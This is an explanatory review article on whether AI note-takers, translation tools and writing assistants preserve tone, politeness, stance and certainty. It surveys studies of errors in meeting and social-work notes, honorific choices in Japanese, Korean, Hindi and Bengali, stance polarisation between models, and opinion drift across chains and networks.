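Otter.ai, which sells a note-taking tool, tested newer models on 570 hours of artificial meetings. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of OpenAI models assigned 49% of action items to the right person when it had only the audio. This rose to 69% when it also had emails, slides, earlier meetings and samples of the speakers' voices. A set of Google models rose from 7% to 63%.

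The 7% probably reflects missing names more than misunderstanding, because a model with only the audio may be unable to match voices to names. Commercial tools often have the names of the people on a call. But even with all the extra material, both sets of models assigned about a third of the tasks to the wrong person or to nobody. An employee wrongly named beside a task seems to have promised to do it, and may look unreliable a week later if it isn't done.

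Automatic checks can miss statements that swap the speakers or change the tense. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, used software to decide whether statements followed from telephone conversations, and the statements it wrongly accepted often had these errors. In one case, a speaker said that another man acted in the television comedy *Murphy Brown*, and the software accepted a statement that the speaker acted in it.

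### AI notes in social work

The most detailed evidence from a real workplace comes from British social work, where local authorities have adopted AI note-taking quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used these tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the results in a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

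Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. The tools saved some of them several hours a week, and social workers felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to type. But they also found invented text in their records. One set of notes contained a claim that a person had had suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Another social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Notes could also include the weather or somebody's pets but neglect distressing arguments between a child's parents.

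The wording matters to the child as well as to the social worker. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said in the webinar that adults sometimes ask to see the files about their childhood. They would have no way to know whether a cold phrase came from the social worker or the software.

Morgan compares his department's tool to a Dictaphone with a typist. That comparison fits a transcript better than a summary. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes an argument that similar tools in medicine behave more like another clinician in the room, because they select and rephrase what patients say.

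His department requires staff to edit every note. Elsewhere, according to Bruff, some people spend two minutes checking a record, while others go through it line by line and save no time. None of the social workers reported errors in their own final records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' work, so some of them were probably too confident about their own checking.

A consistent slant is harder to catch than an invented symptom. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports a 2025 study led by Sam Rickman, which found that AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. When women had similar needs, the summaries were more likely to omit them or describe them in less serious terms. A social worker who checks one woman's summary against her notes might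 find nothing wrong, because the pattern shows up only across many people. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, likewise warns that persistent, low-level gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy. It isn't clear which models councils use, so the number of real records affected is unknown.

Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, also points out that AI notes might still be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. Interviews can't settle this, since they show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. For a more direct test in general practice, a University of Oxford project plans to have doctors and patients review recordings of consultations and compare the doctors' own notes with the AI versions.

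No comparable public study seems to exist for the summaries that Teams, Zoom or Otter produce from business meetings. Otter's own test used invented meetings and didn't measure tone. Researchers could check this by asking the people on a call whether the notes accurately convey their views and how strongly they held them. Until someone does, claims that a particular product preserves or distorts tone are largely guesswork.

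### Speaking for the record

People may also change what they say because they know an AI is taking notes, in which case even a perfect summary would miss their real opinion. Several practitioners Barry interviewed have seen this happen. One says workers drop keywords into the conversation so that the summary will pick them up. Another says people speak for the record when they would otherwise have thought aloud.

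People have some reason to be careful about what they say when an AI notetaker is present. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, warns that confidential information and remarks that later look incriminating could reach people who shouldn't see them. Tom might decide not to admit that two of his offices are struggling if the admission will be searchable for years.

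There is little research on this. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), an AI tool interrupted meetings to ask whether the discussion still served its goals, and six of 11 participants feared that it would judge them or call them out for straying off topic. A silent note-taker is less intrusive, so it might worry people less. The social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews had seen a recording device change the atmosphere of a conversation, especially with children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews, a history most colleagues on a call don't share.

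Other evidence suggests that many employees don't mind being recorded. *AutoMeet* (2025) describes a survey that asked staff at an automotive engineering company whether they would let software record their meetings to write the minutes and then delete the recording. The 41 answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The most common objection was the risk to confidential information. But someone can agree to a recording and still say less once it starts, and no experiment seems to have compared what similar teams say with and without an AI note-taker.

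People can be more open with software than with each other. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants liked talking to an AI agent and told it about their frustrations with meetings, but the colleagues who talked too much didn't change their behaviour.

Suppliers and supporters say that AI notes help quieter participants by letting them listen and speak without having to write everything down. The social workers' experience partly supports this. Tools that try to draw quiet people in have been less successful. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host told groups that some members didn't feel comfortable speaking, and the others mostly ignored it. People still rated the meetings more highly when the co-host was there.

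Meeting notes can also harm quiet people. If a summary omits the only remark someone made in an hour, it includes nothing they said, whereas a talkative colleague can lose several remarks and still be well represented.

The benefit to absent colleagues is easier to believe, because they would often have no notes otherwise. But they are also the least able to notice what the notes leave out. If Priya's boss reads that the team agreed to an earlier deadline, she has no reason to ask Tom whether his offices can meet it.

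## Do translation tools carry politeness and register between languages?

Korean, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali mark the relationship between people in their grammar, so a tool translating an English message into one of them may have to add information about that relationship that the original doesn't contain.

Suppose, in another invented example, that Dana also needs figures from Kenji Mori in the Osaka office and writes, "Please send me the March figures by noon on Thursday." Here are two possible Japanese versions:

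> Mokuyō no shōgo made ni sangatsu no sūji o okutte kudasai.
>
> Mokuyō no shōgo made ni sangatsu no sūji o o-okuri itadakenai deshō ka.

Both versions ask for the same figures by the same time and differ only at the end. *Okutte kudasai* means "please send", which is polite but still an instruction. In the longer version, the prefix *o-* shows respect for Mori's act of sending, *itadake-* comes from a humble verb for "receive", and *-nai deshō ka* turns the request into a tentative negative question. Together they mean something like "Might I not humbly receive your sending of the figures?" The same construction appears in an email translated in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), where *go-kentō itadakenai deshō ka* means "Could I humbly receive your consideration?"

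Dana's English fits both versions. The right choice depends on whether Mori outranks her, how well they know each other and how annoyed she wants to sound. A director might find *okutte kudasai* abrupt, while an old friend might find the humble version strangely distant. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, systems often choose the wrong level of politeness unless someone specifies it. Some translations are too casual, and some misuse honorifics.

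Korean requires a similar choice. *Bonae juseyo* and *bonae jusipsio* both mean "please send it", but *jusipsio* is more formal. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that LLM judges often confused these two levels. The judges' average agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple rule that checked the verb endings. A rule like this can show which level a translation uses, but not whether that level suits the recipient.

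### Respect for people outside the conversation

In Hindi and Bengali, the sender also chooses how much respect to show people they only mention. "She is a doctor" can be *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi, which shows respect for her, or *vaha chikitsak hai*, which doesn't. If Dana tells a colleague in Delhi that Priya, her head of finance, is worried, the translation tool's wording determines how respectfully Dana speaks of Priya.

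Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, studied these choices in the introductions of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. Hindi articles used honorific forms about 4.5 times as often as plain ones for men, but only about twice as often for women. The Bengali article on Malala Yousafzai, for example, used honorifics, while the Hindi one used plain forms.

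The researchers then had six language models write short English descriptions of people and translate them. When the descriptions included names, GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi translations. The paper gives the figure for Hindi Wikipedia as 77.9% in one place and 86.6% in another, apparently because the researchers swapped the Hindi and Bengali results, but GPT-4o's rate was well below both. The difference can't be treated as an error rate because Wikipedia has no official rule on honorifics, and even the native speakers consulted disagreed about some of the same people. The models are also old, but the result does suggest that a translation can make a colleague sound less respected than the sender intended, even if it keeps everything the message says about her.

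A model may also switch politeness levels partway through a text. In formal letters, Bengali (also called Bangla) requires *apni* for "you", while *tumi* is for peers and juniors. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that models writing formal applications sometimes used both in one document. They tested writing from scratch, so the rate may differ for translation. A tool that translates each sentence separately seems especially prone to this mistake, because it has no record of which form it used before.

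### From accurate meaning to social fit

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far to measure these failures. They took film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, selected lines that looked hard to translate, and tested all twelve translation directions. They had 5,624 scenarios after removing offensive material.

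For each scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the speakers and their situation and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 16 on average. Questions in the meaning layer checked facts such as names and quantities. Those in the intent layer checked, for example, whether a request still worked as a request and had the right tone. Those in the social layer checked register, honorifics and whether the wording suited the relationship. Gemini then marked the translations against the checklists.

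The researchers tested seven language models and three dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting 89.8% of the criteria, while Tiny Aya, a small language model, met 44.1%. All ten did best on meaning, worse on intent and worst on social fit. The table shows their average success rates for each type of question.

| Type of question | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
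|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 69.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Intent | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Social fit | 51.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

In one Indonesian line, a speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version was accurate, and it scored 0.895 on CometKiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality, which put it in the top quarter. But it met only two of the 23 criteria on the checklist because it was too cold. It uses the formal ending *-seumnida*, which suits a news bulletin better than a consoling remark.

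The score of two out of 23 exaggerates how bad the translation is. More than 80% of the study's questions concern intent or social fit, so a single formal ending can cause a translation to fail many of them. Google Translate also received only the sentence, with nothing to show that the line called for warmth, whereas the language models received a description of the scene. This makes it unfair to compare their skill, but people who paste one line of an email into a translation app leave out the context too.

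The problem with standard measures goes beyond this example. Haznitrama and Oh compared four of them with the checklists, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations. Of the translations that scored in the top quarter on each measure, 10% to 12% met no more than 60% of the checklist criteria. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of the criteria. A company that chose a translation tool by such a measure could reject one that adapts well to the people involved.

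### How much of the fall comes from the judge?

Eleven native speakers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 75.4% of them and were generally more lenient than the judge. Haznitrama and Oh estimate that applying the speakers' standards would raise the scores by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, with the largest increases for intent and social fit. The judge's strictness may therefore explain some of the fall in scores between the layers.

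It probably isn't the whole explanation. In Arabic, the same adjustment raises the overall score by less than two points, yet the drop from the meaning score to the social-fit score is about as large as in Bengali and Indonesian. The native speakers also saw only the translations, so they may have been lenient because they couldn't see what had been lost from the original lines.

The order of the layers is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two of the language models scored about 16 points higher on six-turn conversations than on single lines, but most of the improvement seems to have come from how Gemini wrote the checklists. In a small follow-up test, the same lines scored 22 to 24 points higher with the conversation checklists than with the single-line ones.

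Small language models played the recipients and replied to each translation. They sometimes broke character and refused to answer (in up to 12.6% of Bengali replies), but excluding these replies barely changed the scores. The greater weakness is that a simulated reply can't show whether a real person would have felt slighted.

Subtitles are also a poor substitute for office messages. Scriptwriters invented the conversations, and many of the subtitles are themselves translations from a third language. Film characters also comfort, threaten and insult each other more often than colleagues usually do. Office messages have a narrower range of tone, which might make them easier to translate, but rank matters more in them. None of the tests involved English or German either. Tools probably have more trouble with social fit than with facts in office messages too, but the failure rates may not be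 the same.

### Telling the tool what a translation is for

A translator who knows the purpose of a message can make some of these choices sensibly. This is the central idea of Skopos theory, which is named after the Greek word for "purpose" and associated with the translation scholar Hans Vermeer. On this view, a translation is good if it serves its purpose, so there is no single correct version to compare others with. Markus needs a version of Dana's note that uses *du* and sounds natural. A lawyer investigating a complaint about Dana's manner might prefer an awkward, literal version that shows how blunt she was.

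A translator working this way needs a brief, meaning a description of the audience and purpose. Haznitrama and Oh tested four briefs with seven language models on about 1,090 difficult scenarios:

| Brief | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Literal translation, no context | 36.4% |
| Literal translation, with a description of the situation | 40.3% |
| Purpose, audience, style and situation | 49.0% |
| Freer adaptation, with notes on both languages and cultures | 51.3% |

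The rise from 36.4% to 51.3% is encouraging, but it overstates what an ordinary user would gain. The two literal briefs ruled out adapting tone or register, which is much of what the checklists score. Part of the improvement came from lifting a restriction that few users would impose. A simple request to translate the line would have been a fairer baseline.

The benefit also varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% to 75.2%, while Tiny Aya rose only from 25.9% to 30.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the checklists from the same kind of cultural notes that the fullest brief contained. The researchers found no sign that it scored its own translations too generously, but it could still have benefited from writing the checklists. Two of the cheaper models did worse with the fullest brief than with the one before it, although for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite,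 the researchers had chosen some of the hard cases from its own earlier failures.

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, used a fairer comparison. They asked models to translate English sentences with and without a short note about the audience and purpose, and didn't forbid adaptation in either case. One sentence was "I am glad that you agree", which a woman had written sarcastically to a friend. Without the note, the French translation used the formal *vous* and sounded sincere. With it, the model used the familiar *tu* and wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The word *finalement* ("in the end") has no counterpart in the English, but it conveys the sarcasm by hinting that the friend took her time to agree.

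Merx and colleagues scored how well each translation suited its purpose from 0 to 100. In their study of five languages, the notes raised this score by about ten points for all but the smallest model, and the score for preserving meaning by 2.6. The notes helped most with conversation and least with instructions such as how-to articles. In a wider test, the gains were larger for Arabic and Japanese, whose grammar marks social distinctions more heavily, than for French, Italian and Dutch.

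Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the judge in these tests and was always given the note. Its suitability scores agreed fairly well with a native speaker's in French, but much less well in Khmer and Ukrainian. The native speakers' ratings still show why it is useful to score suitability separately from meaning. One gave a Khmer translation full marks for meaning but only 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

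Describing the situation was more useful than naming a tone. This helps senders who don't know the other language. On benchmarks that test control over features such as formality, a plain description gave 96% of the accuracy of an explicit label. Dana may not know that German has *du* and *Sie*, but she can tell the tool that she and Markus have worked together for years.

A translation tool can also write its own notes on the likely setting and audience. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did this using the surrounding paragraph, it gained 80% of the improvement it got from notes prepared by people and a stronger model. An email thread might provide similar clues, though it won't necessarily show who outranks whom. Longer instructions can make very small models translate worse. Adding a note raised one such model's rate of complete failure in Javanese from 7% to 45.5%. The model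 often answered in Indonesian, or replied to a question instead of translating it.

### Work emails in Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues provide the evidence closest to ordinary work. Employees of a large American technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor, asking for a deadline extension, declining an event outside working hours, disagreeing with a timeline, apologising for incorrect data and saying thank you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese three times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt only asked for a translation, another explained that an American was writing to a Japanese superior, and the longest also described Japanese business etiquette.

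With the simple request, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added the respectful ending *-san* or *-sama*. When told who was writing to whom, it used the family name, and with the etiquette instructions it mostly added a job title too. It also stopped thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing, which can seem presumptuous in Japanese.

Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate the emails were. The simple translations averaged 5.52, those made with information about the recipient 5.72, and those made with full instructions 5.83. The readers' stated willingness to do what the emails asked rose from 5.41 to 5.64. These are small improvements on translations that most readers already found acceptable. The differences might be smaller in an office, because each participant saw all three versions of every email, while a real supervisor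 would see only one.

Most of the gain in appropriateness came from specifying the relationship between sender and recipient. The difference between the two longer requests was too small to distinguish from chance. Anyone can specify the relationship, and a translation tool could easily include a field for it.

More adaptation isn't always better, though. In the email asking for an extension, the employee explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The Japanese translation made with full instructions added *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor might read this as a conventional way to show respect. But the employee didn't admit a mistake in his email, and if he can't read Japanese, he won't know that the translation added an admission.

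The raters couldn't have noticed this problem because they never saw the English. They judged only whether the tone suited the situation. Translation can make an email more appropriate but less faithful to the sender's tone. How much adaptation a sender should accept is a harder question, which human interpreters also face.

All the emails also went from a junior employee to a superior. Tenzer and colleagues suggest that tools could offer a "Japanese workplace" setting, but one based on these instructions would make Dana sound like Mori's junior even if she were his boss, so tools would need a separate setting for rank.

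Translation into English has different risks. Tenzer and colleagues imagine an American asking whether a report will be ready by five. A Japanese colleague who has doubts might reply *kanō desu*, "it is possible", and a literal translation would sound like a yes. Japanese also often leaves out the subject of a sentence. *JP-TL-Bench* explains that systems translating into English often fill it in wrongly, so the wrong person appears to have done something. In a message about late figures, this could shift the blame.

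### Live speech and altered voices

In speech, tone is in the voice as well as the words, so a live translation can be in the right register and still lose the speaker's irritation. There is little evidence on how listeners judge the tone of translated speech at work. In *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (Geleta, Sodoma and Gamper, 2025), 47 people listened to simulated work meetings in languages such as Greek and Mandarin, with English translations. Comprehension doubled when each translated voice seemed to come from the speaker's position on the screen, and listeners found this arrangement clearer.

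However, the bilingual speakers recorded the English versions themselves, so the experiment can't show whether translation software would have preserved their tone. Its results are relevant to tone mainly because listeners need to know who is speaking. If Dana can't tell whose translated words she is hearing, she may think the wrong person is annoyed with her.

Tools have also mistranslated the small remarks that keep a conversation orderly. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), users of live translation on calls complained that it mistranslated questions such as who should speak first, sometimes so badly that the translation seemed to introduce a new topic. A speaker who politely offered someone else a turn could then seem to have ignored them. *LINC* (2025) describes a meeting tool that added emoji to its live transcript, and the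 researchers observed that these helped convey the conversation's emotional tone. Emoji convey tone more crudely than a voice does, but speakers can see them and object.

Other software changes the voice but not the words. In *StarGAN-based Emotional Voice Conversion for Japanese Phrases* (2021), ten listeners labelled the emotion in recorded speech. They heard anger in 90% of the original angry recordings, but in only 3.3% of the versions that software had made neutral. The software was less successful at adding anger, which listeners recognised only 35.6% of the time. The percentages are rough because the test used only ten listeners and short phrases, but the drop from 90% to 3.3% clearly shows that the software hid the anger.

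SoftVoice, the call-centre system mentioned earlier, works on the same idea by adjusting features such as pitch and intensity. SoftBank reports that it had no measurable effect on call quality or on the time operators took to handle calls. This doesn't show whether operators could still tell which customers were about to leave. A customer may complain in mild words and rely on his voice to show that he has had enough, and the operator might not notice once the system has softened his voice.

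## What happens when AI helps both to write and to read a message?

Suppose Priya emails the team to ask whether the regional offices should get an earlier deadline. Dana is mildly in favour. She types "fine with the earlier deadline, on balance" into a writing tool, which expands it into three paragraphs about planning, cash flow and a smoother month-end. Priya has eleven replies to read, so she asks her own tool to summarise them. It puts "strongly supports the change" next to Dana's name.

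Both tools have worked normally. An email supporting something usually gives reasons, and anyone who reads three paragraphs of them might conclude that the writer cares a lot. But Dana didn't mind much either way, and Priya may now count on Dana's support against Tom.

### Passing an opinion through two models

Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version of this exchange. They gave a language model a debate proposition and a position on it from their five-point scale of agreement, then asked for an argument of up to 100 words that fitted the position without mentioning its label. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. They ran 100 trials for every combination of the 112 propositions and five positions.

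They recorded the results in a transition matrix, a table with one row for each position that went in and one column for each position that came out. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that position *i* comes out as position *j*, so each row adds up to 1. If the models preserved every position, the entries on the diagonal would all be 1 and the rest would be 0. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the mean of the diagonal, averaged over all the propositions:

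SPR = (*T*₁₁ + *T*₂₂ + *T*₃₃ + *T*₄₄ + *T*₅₅) / 5

Random guessing would score 0.2. The table shows the diagonal for GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompts, then with the best fix the researchers found.

| Position given to the writer | Recovered, ordinary prompts | Recovered, with checking and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.722 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.607 |
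| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.666 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.918 |
| Mean (SPR) | 0.593 | 0.775 |

With the ordinary prompts, GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong opinions but almost never preserved mild ones. The mean gives all five positions equal weight, which may overstate the model's performance. If every sender held a mild opinion, as Dana does, the rate would be about 0.14. The best of the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, scored 0.686.

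About four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors were polarisation, where a mild opinion comes out as a strong one on the same side. This happened to 78% of the "agree" arguments and 86% of the "disagree" ones. In 30% of neutral cases, the second call classified the writer as taking a side (deviation from neutrality). Flipping, where an opinion comes out on the opposite side, affected 8% of the "agree" cases and almost none of the others. It was more common in some weaker models, and was the most frequent error in two of them.

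Most of the remedies failed. GPT-4o-mini initially scored 0.570. The researchers removed the randomness from its choice of position, changed the order of the options, gave it worked examples, had it name the position before picking a letter, and told it to check its work, but its score stayed between 0.56 and 0.59.

GPT-5.4 responded better. Telling it to check its work at both stages raised its score from 0.593 to 0.613, and telling it to do so as an impartial reviewer raised the score to 0.637. Adding a medium level of reasoning, which lets the model work through the problem before it answers, brought the score to 0.775. Liu and colleagues didn't test the extra reasoning without the checking instructions, so the reasoning alone may have produced most of the gain.

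The gain was almost entirely in judging how strongly the writer felt. If "agree" and "agree strongly" count as one answer, and the two kinds of disagreement as another, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.92 with the ordinary prompts and 0.91 with the best remedy. The remedy reduced flipping but made the model more likely to see an opinion in a neutral argument. Overall, it would not have helped a manager who only wants to know who is for and who is against.

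### Is the drift real?

In this experiment, a label stood in for the sender, which made the task harder in one way than expanding a real draft. A tool given the draft "fine with the earlier deadline, on balance" can keep the words "on balance", but the models had to find their own way to sound only mildly convinced. The ban on mentioning the label may also have discouraged them from using the simplest wording, "I'm mildly in favour".

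It may also be unreasonable to expect anyone to tell "agree" from "agree strongly" in 100 words of argument. Liu and colleagues reply that if the difference were just hard to see, errors would go in both directions, but all nine models made mild opinions stronger more often than they made strong ones milder. This rules out simple confusion, but the models reading the arguments might still pick the strong label whenever an argument is one-sided. That would be a fault in how they use the scale, and it might never appear in an ordinary summary.

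The researchers therefore asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". Twenty of the arguments were meant to disagree mildly. Most of the people recognised the mildness and labelled all 20 "disagree", but GPT-5.4 labelled all 20 "disagree strongly".

The "agree" arguments went wrong earlier, when GPT-5.4 wrote them. It was supposed to agree mildly that people should abandon AI, but one of its arguments began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Most of the people read all 20 as disagreement, and no person or AI could have recovered the original position from them.

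Individual people matched the majority's label 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's own label counted towards the majority. It also covers only one proposition, and an unusual one, since a model might handle an argument for abolishing AI differently from one about fuel tax. So the study shows that both writing and reading can cause drift, but not how much each contributes in general.

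For office email, the exact score matters less than the finding that mild opinions are most at risk. Such opinions are probably common at work, where most people don't feel strongly about most deadlines. The experiment used the same model to write and to read the messages, so giving everyone in a company the same tool wouldn't by itself solve the problem. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.4, which the researchers ran in March 2026.

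### What happens over several passes

Priya might paste her summary into a report, and her boss might have another tool condense the report. Liu and colleagues suggest studying such chains by applying the transition matrix repeatedly. With GPT-5.4, most mild agreement becomes "agree strongly" on the first pass, and 99.6% of what is already at "agree strongly" stays there on the next, so the middle of the scale would gradually empty.

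That is a prediction from labels. Experiments that pass actual text along a chain of models, as in the children's game of telephone, give a more complicated picture. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, describe early work by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), whose chains showed human-like biases, for example towards gender stereotypes and information about threats. Perez and colleagues then passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models, and looked for attractors, meaning values that texts drift towards wherever they start. They fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of each chain:

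final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

When *s* is between 0 and 1, the attractor is at *I* / (1 − *s*) and its strength is 1 − *s*. In the earlier example of Dana's five emails, the tool multiplied every sentiment score by 0.25, so *s* is 0.25 and *I* is 0. The attractor is therefore at 0 (neutral), with a strength of 0.75. A second pass would move the score of her furious complaint from −0.2 to −0.05.

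In the experiments, the pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and stronger when they could continue it or take inspiration from it. Rephrasing left the spread of positive and negative texts largely intact even after 50 steps, but rude or offensive language disappeared quickly in all three tasks. An office tool that expands a short note has more freedom than one that rephrases it. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier.

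*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model had to share the important parts of a text with the next AI. The ten starting texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners, but their confidence ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. By the end, all ten scored about 4.4, so the hedged texts had become more confident and the emphatic ones less so.

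This looks like the reverse of polarisation, since strong wording became milder. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. A model that expands a position adds arguments for it, which makes the writer sound more committed, while a model that passes on the main points drops both emphasis and doubt. So Dana's mild agreement could sound stronger after her tool expands it, and a furious objection could sound milder after Priya's tool condenses it.

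Minority views also tended to disappear. A text that presented three perspectives on data privacy retained fewer than one on average after 100 steps, with most of the loss in the first 20. The count relied on keywords, so it may have missed perspectives that survived in other words. Still, a chain of summaries seems an unreliable way to get Tom's objection to the board.

Few office messages pass through even ten tools, so the early steps matter most. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. Nearly all the change in expressed certainty came on the first pass for sentences from scientific papers, but it kept building up for those from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

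Belem and colleagues suggest that the radiology sentences lost more uncertainty because they contained more to begin with. They had almost five expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.5 in the scientific sentences. Dana's original note to Markus had two hedges in 46 words, which is closer to the rate in the radiology reports.

A language model judged the certainty in that study. Its judgements matched the consensus of 129 people better than a typical individual's did, but those people agreed with each other only weakly, so the exact percentages are rough. The levelling off is easier to trust because *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models repeatedly revised scientific abstracts, they made most of their edits in the first few rounds.

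The evidence on how to slow the drift is mixed. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that less randomness and tighter instructions reduced distortion in chains of translations, but Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness made certainty drift more. When they told the models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common, but around 40% of the paraphrases still changed how certain the text sounded. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no standard way to describe or measure such chains, which makes disagreements like this hard to resolve.

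Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote an angry post about leaving a job and ran it through 100 separate chains. After 100 steps, anger was still the main emotion in 94% of the results. They then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, and the figure fell to 59%, with most of the other messages now sounding hopeful. For an anxious post, the share that stayed mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27% at this last step. The experiment used only one post for each emotion, and a language model judged them all, so the percentages could easily differ for other messages. But if the pattern holds, a company that wants to preserve a complaint should pay most attention to the tool that presents it to the person who has to act on it.

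### When everyone's messages pass through the same tool

Small changes can accumulate across many messages, as well as when one message passes down a chain. A tool can make the same small change to thousands of separate messages, and the people who read them then write messages of their own. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this accumulation across messages in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*.

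The researchers first had nine models improve posts from Twitter (now X) or turn arguments into posts, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Most of the models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, made them more favourable to every topic except atheism.

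In one example, a feminist wrote a wry post guessing that wanting a better world made her "ugly". The post scored 0.70, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a proud declaration that scored 0.97.

These scores measure how confident the software was that a text was in favour, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the writer felt. Removing irony or clumsy wording could raise the score just by making the writer's position clearer. But greater clarity should move opposing posts towards 0 and supporting posts towards 1, whereas the models tended to move both in the same direction.

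Some edits reversed the writer's position. Gemma 3 12B made 61% of the posts against feminism read as supportive, but only 0.4% of the supportive posts read as opposed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19% and 1%. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main results because few people would knowingly publish a post that contradicts their views. One sarcastic post, which mocked alarm about melting ice and used the hashtag "climatechangehoax", became an earnest call for climate action. An office tool might similarly make a sarcastic "Great, another extension" sound sincere.

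### How a small edit can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues then put the edits into a mathematical model of how opinions spread. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people express their current opinions, the tool alters what they express, and everyone reads the altered versions. Each person then forms a new opinion:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions read

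The number λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view. The average can weight some colleagues more than others. In the next round, people express their new opinions, which already include some of the tool's influence, and the tool alters those opinions again.

Suppose everyone in Dana's company starts at 0.4 on the earlier deadline, slightly against it, and the tool moves every message a tenth of the way towards 0.9. The first messages are then at 0.45. If λ is 0.3, everyone's opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.435. When they write again, the tool raises their messages from 0.435 to about 0.48, and their opinions move to 0.457. The next round takes their opinions to 0.471, and they eventually settle at about 0.495. That is a shift of 0.095, about 1.9 times the 0.05 by which the tool changed the first messages.

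Opinions stop moving because the original view keeps pulling them back. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence as they receive, the amplification is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × *p*)

where *p* is the strength of the tool's pull, here 0.1. With λ at 0.1, it rises to 4.7. With λ at 0.6, it is only 0.6, so the final shift is smaller than the first edit. Whether a network amplifies a tool's bias or dampens it depends on how easily its members change their minds.

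The researchers also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, using the edits they had measured from Gemma 3 12B. When 60% of users had the tool edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the size of the initial edit. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*, gives 9.2, a figure from an earlier version of the study that tested four models. Both figures are maximums across many settings, and the shift can be small even when the ratio is high, because the initial edit may be tiny.

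The model used real connections between accounts but simulated the opinions and the stubbornness. It also assumes that readers take every edited message at face value. If Markus learns to discount the enthusiasm in his colleagues' emails, the feedback will be weaker.

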